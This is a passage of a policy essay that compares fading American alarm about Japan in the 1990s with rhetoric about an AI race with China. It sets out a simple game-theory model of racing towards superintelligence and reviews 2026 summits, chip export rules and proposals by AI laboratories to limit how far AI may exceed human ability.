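The simplest explanation for why alarm about Japan faded is that its economy stopped growing, so there was less to fear. Responsible Statecraft gives this explanation and expects alarm about China to fade the same way. But Japan's economy was barely growing by 1992, and its favourable rating in Gallup polls stayed at about half until 1995. Gallup points out that in 1991 Americans had not yet noticed the effects of Japan's crash. The slump better explains why the alarm never came back than why it ended when it did.

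The state of the American economy fits the dates better. Japan's favorable rating among Americans fell from 69 per cent in 1989 to 48 per cent in late 1991, when the United States was in recession or barely out of it, and recovered when growth picked up in the middle of the decade. Norman writes in *Favorable Views of Japan, China Keep Climbing* that fears of Japan receded as Americans regained confidence in their own economy. On this account, alarm about a rival partly reflects people's unhappiness with conditions at home.

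A third explanation is that the important technology changed. By 1995 the personal computer and the internet mattered more than memory chips, and American companies dominated both. The effect of this change is hard to separate from that of the boom, which those technologies helped to cause. American firms had regained first place in chip sales by 1993, but Japan's rating had not improved, so a lead in the old technology was not enough.

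The end of the Cold War is the most ambiguous explanation. *Anatomy of a Scare* (2009), a history of the alarm from 1980 to 1993, treats the Cold War's end as a cause of the alarm, because Japan replaced the Soviet Union as the greatest threat in Americans' minds. The book also lists party politics, the media and Reagan's economic policies as causes. During Reagan's first term, Japanese investors bought about 35 per cent of the debt the Treasury sold.

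The end of the Cold War could still have helped to end the alarm later, when Washington found a new use for its alliance with Japan. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, while President Clinton was strengthening defence cooperation with Japan. Gallup notes that Japan's rating jumped to 65 per cent during this period. But the economy was also recovering, and annual polls cannot separate the two effects.

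Each explanation implies a different condition for the end of alarm about China.

| Explanation for Japan | What should end alarm about China | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's slump | Years of slow Chinese growth that Americans notice | Growth has slowed, but nearly half of Americans think China has overtaken them or soon will |
| American boom | Americans' renewed confidence in their own country | Most Americans think their country's power is declining |
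| New technology | An important industry in which China is far behind | Chinese AI models are only months behind |
| A new use for the rival | A danger against which Washington needs Beijing's help | Trump and Xi have discussed Iran and oil shipping, but as a side issue |

None of these conditions clearly holds, yet hostility to China has fallen since 2024, as Responsible Statecraft predicted but without the cause it proposed. The Chicago Council's finding about Democrats suggests another cause, that some Americans now worry more about their own government than about China's. This is almost the opposite of 1991, when discontent at home made Japan look worse. This effect might reverse once Democrats are in power.

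### How belief in a race can start one

Race rhetoric might also last because it can cause the race it describes. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The payoffs below are invented. The American payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
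| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country does best if both hold back. Racing alone is worse, because the winner might lose control of what it built or provoke a war. But holding back while the other races is the worst result.

If one government thinks the other will race with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *q*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 3 − *q*. Racing is better when 3 − *q* is greater than 4 − 4*q*, that is, when *q* is above one third.

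If Washington thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will race, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing is worth 2.8, so it holds back. If two years of speeches and testimony then raise the estimate to 50 per cent, although China has done nothing new, holding back is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5, so Washington races. Beijing sees this and races too, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had held back. The people who gave the speeches can then point to China's programme as proof that they were right.

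Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call this kind of game a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and argue that the pursuit of superintelligence is one. They list three dangers for a country that races: war, AI that nobody controls, and upheaval in its own political system. If those dangers are large enough, a government that trusts the other to hold back has no reason to race.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses security. In the game above, this is like making lone victory worth 5 instead of 3. Racing then scores 5 rather than 4 if the other side holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the other side races.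 But the formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both countries, and Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the risk of such a disaster.

According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races as both prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas in 1978. Race rhetoric changes little in a prisoner's dilemma, because both governments race anyway, but it can decide the result in a trust dilemma. It can also turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma if it convinces officials that winning is worth any risk. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have compared this danger to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

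The game leaves out a lot, including that real governments can race a little, change their minds and watch each other. If a government could spot the other's racing early enough to recover, holding back alone might be worth 1 instead of 0, and racing would then be the better choice only when *q* was above one half. Inspections would help a government do this, and so would a comfortable lead, which is one argument for export controls. But controls also leave China further behind if the United States races, which gives Beijing more reason to be suspicious.

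In October 2026 Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung asked in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* how to prevent a race to superintelligence. They doubt that one has started, because neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chips. They write that only Washington seems to be spreading the story of such a race. This is fair about superintelligence, but Chinese state media also gladly announced that DeepSeek had put China in front.

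They consider a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, but doubt that governments would accept the necessary inspections. They also think better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in shared research on keeping AI under control, which a country could publish even without an agreement. Their precedent is the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

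Sharing such research would make a race less dangerous, but could also make one more likely. Suppose it added 1.5 to every payoff from racing in the table. Racing alone would then be worth 4.5, more than the 4 from mutual restraint, and both countries would race. Each would end up with 3.5, which is better than the 2 from racing without shared research but worse than the 4 from mutual restraint. The proposal is therefore good if a race is likely anyway, but more doubtful if governments could still agree to hold back.

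### Summits and chip curbs in 2026

Trump was still using race rhetoric in 2026, although he and Xi were getting on well. They met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Shortly before the Washington meeting, Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

After that meeting, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, which is to meet next by November, and a channel for discussing serious incidents. It said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according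 to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts told CBS that the working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

Within a week Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported, and had turned to a voluntary accord with American companies. He evidently saw avoiding a crisis with China as separate from working with it to make AI safer.

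On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips. The new rules also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. Besides the race, a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy may also explain the timing, as Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over it. The leaders were still friendly. Trump told Xi that while the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

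Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the agreement to keep humans in military decisions had nothing to do with competition, AsiaOne reported. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own.

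The agreements therefore covered accidents and weapons but not the speed of AI development. In a close parallel from the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963. It made an accidental war less likely, but the arms race continued, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years. In the game, an incident channel might slightly reduce each side's suspicion, but it does not let either side check whether the other is racing.

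The most direct challenge to the idea of racing came from two of the companies in the race. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). To set the limits, they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how unsure a model is about the next word in a text.

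On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but thought perplexity missed much of what makes models capable and was easy to game. He also thought it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A company could then make its models much more capable while staying under the limit.

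These proposals go further than anything the two governments have agreed to. They are also evidence of a change at OpenAI, which in 2025 cited China in every proposal it sent to the White House. But neither company can bind Chinese companies, and Amodei still ties the length of any slowdown to the democracies' lead over authoritarian states.

Race rhetoric did not weaken in Washington in 2026, although many Americans became less hostile to China. The administration still aimed to win, tightened the chip rules just before a summit and defended the American lead the day after it. But it now combined this rhetoric with diplomacy. The rhetoric would really weaken only if the White House accepted limits on American companies as well as Chinese ones, and it has not offered any. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when tariffs will be the main unresolved issue.
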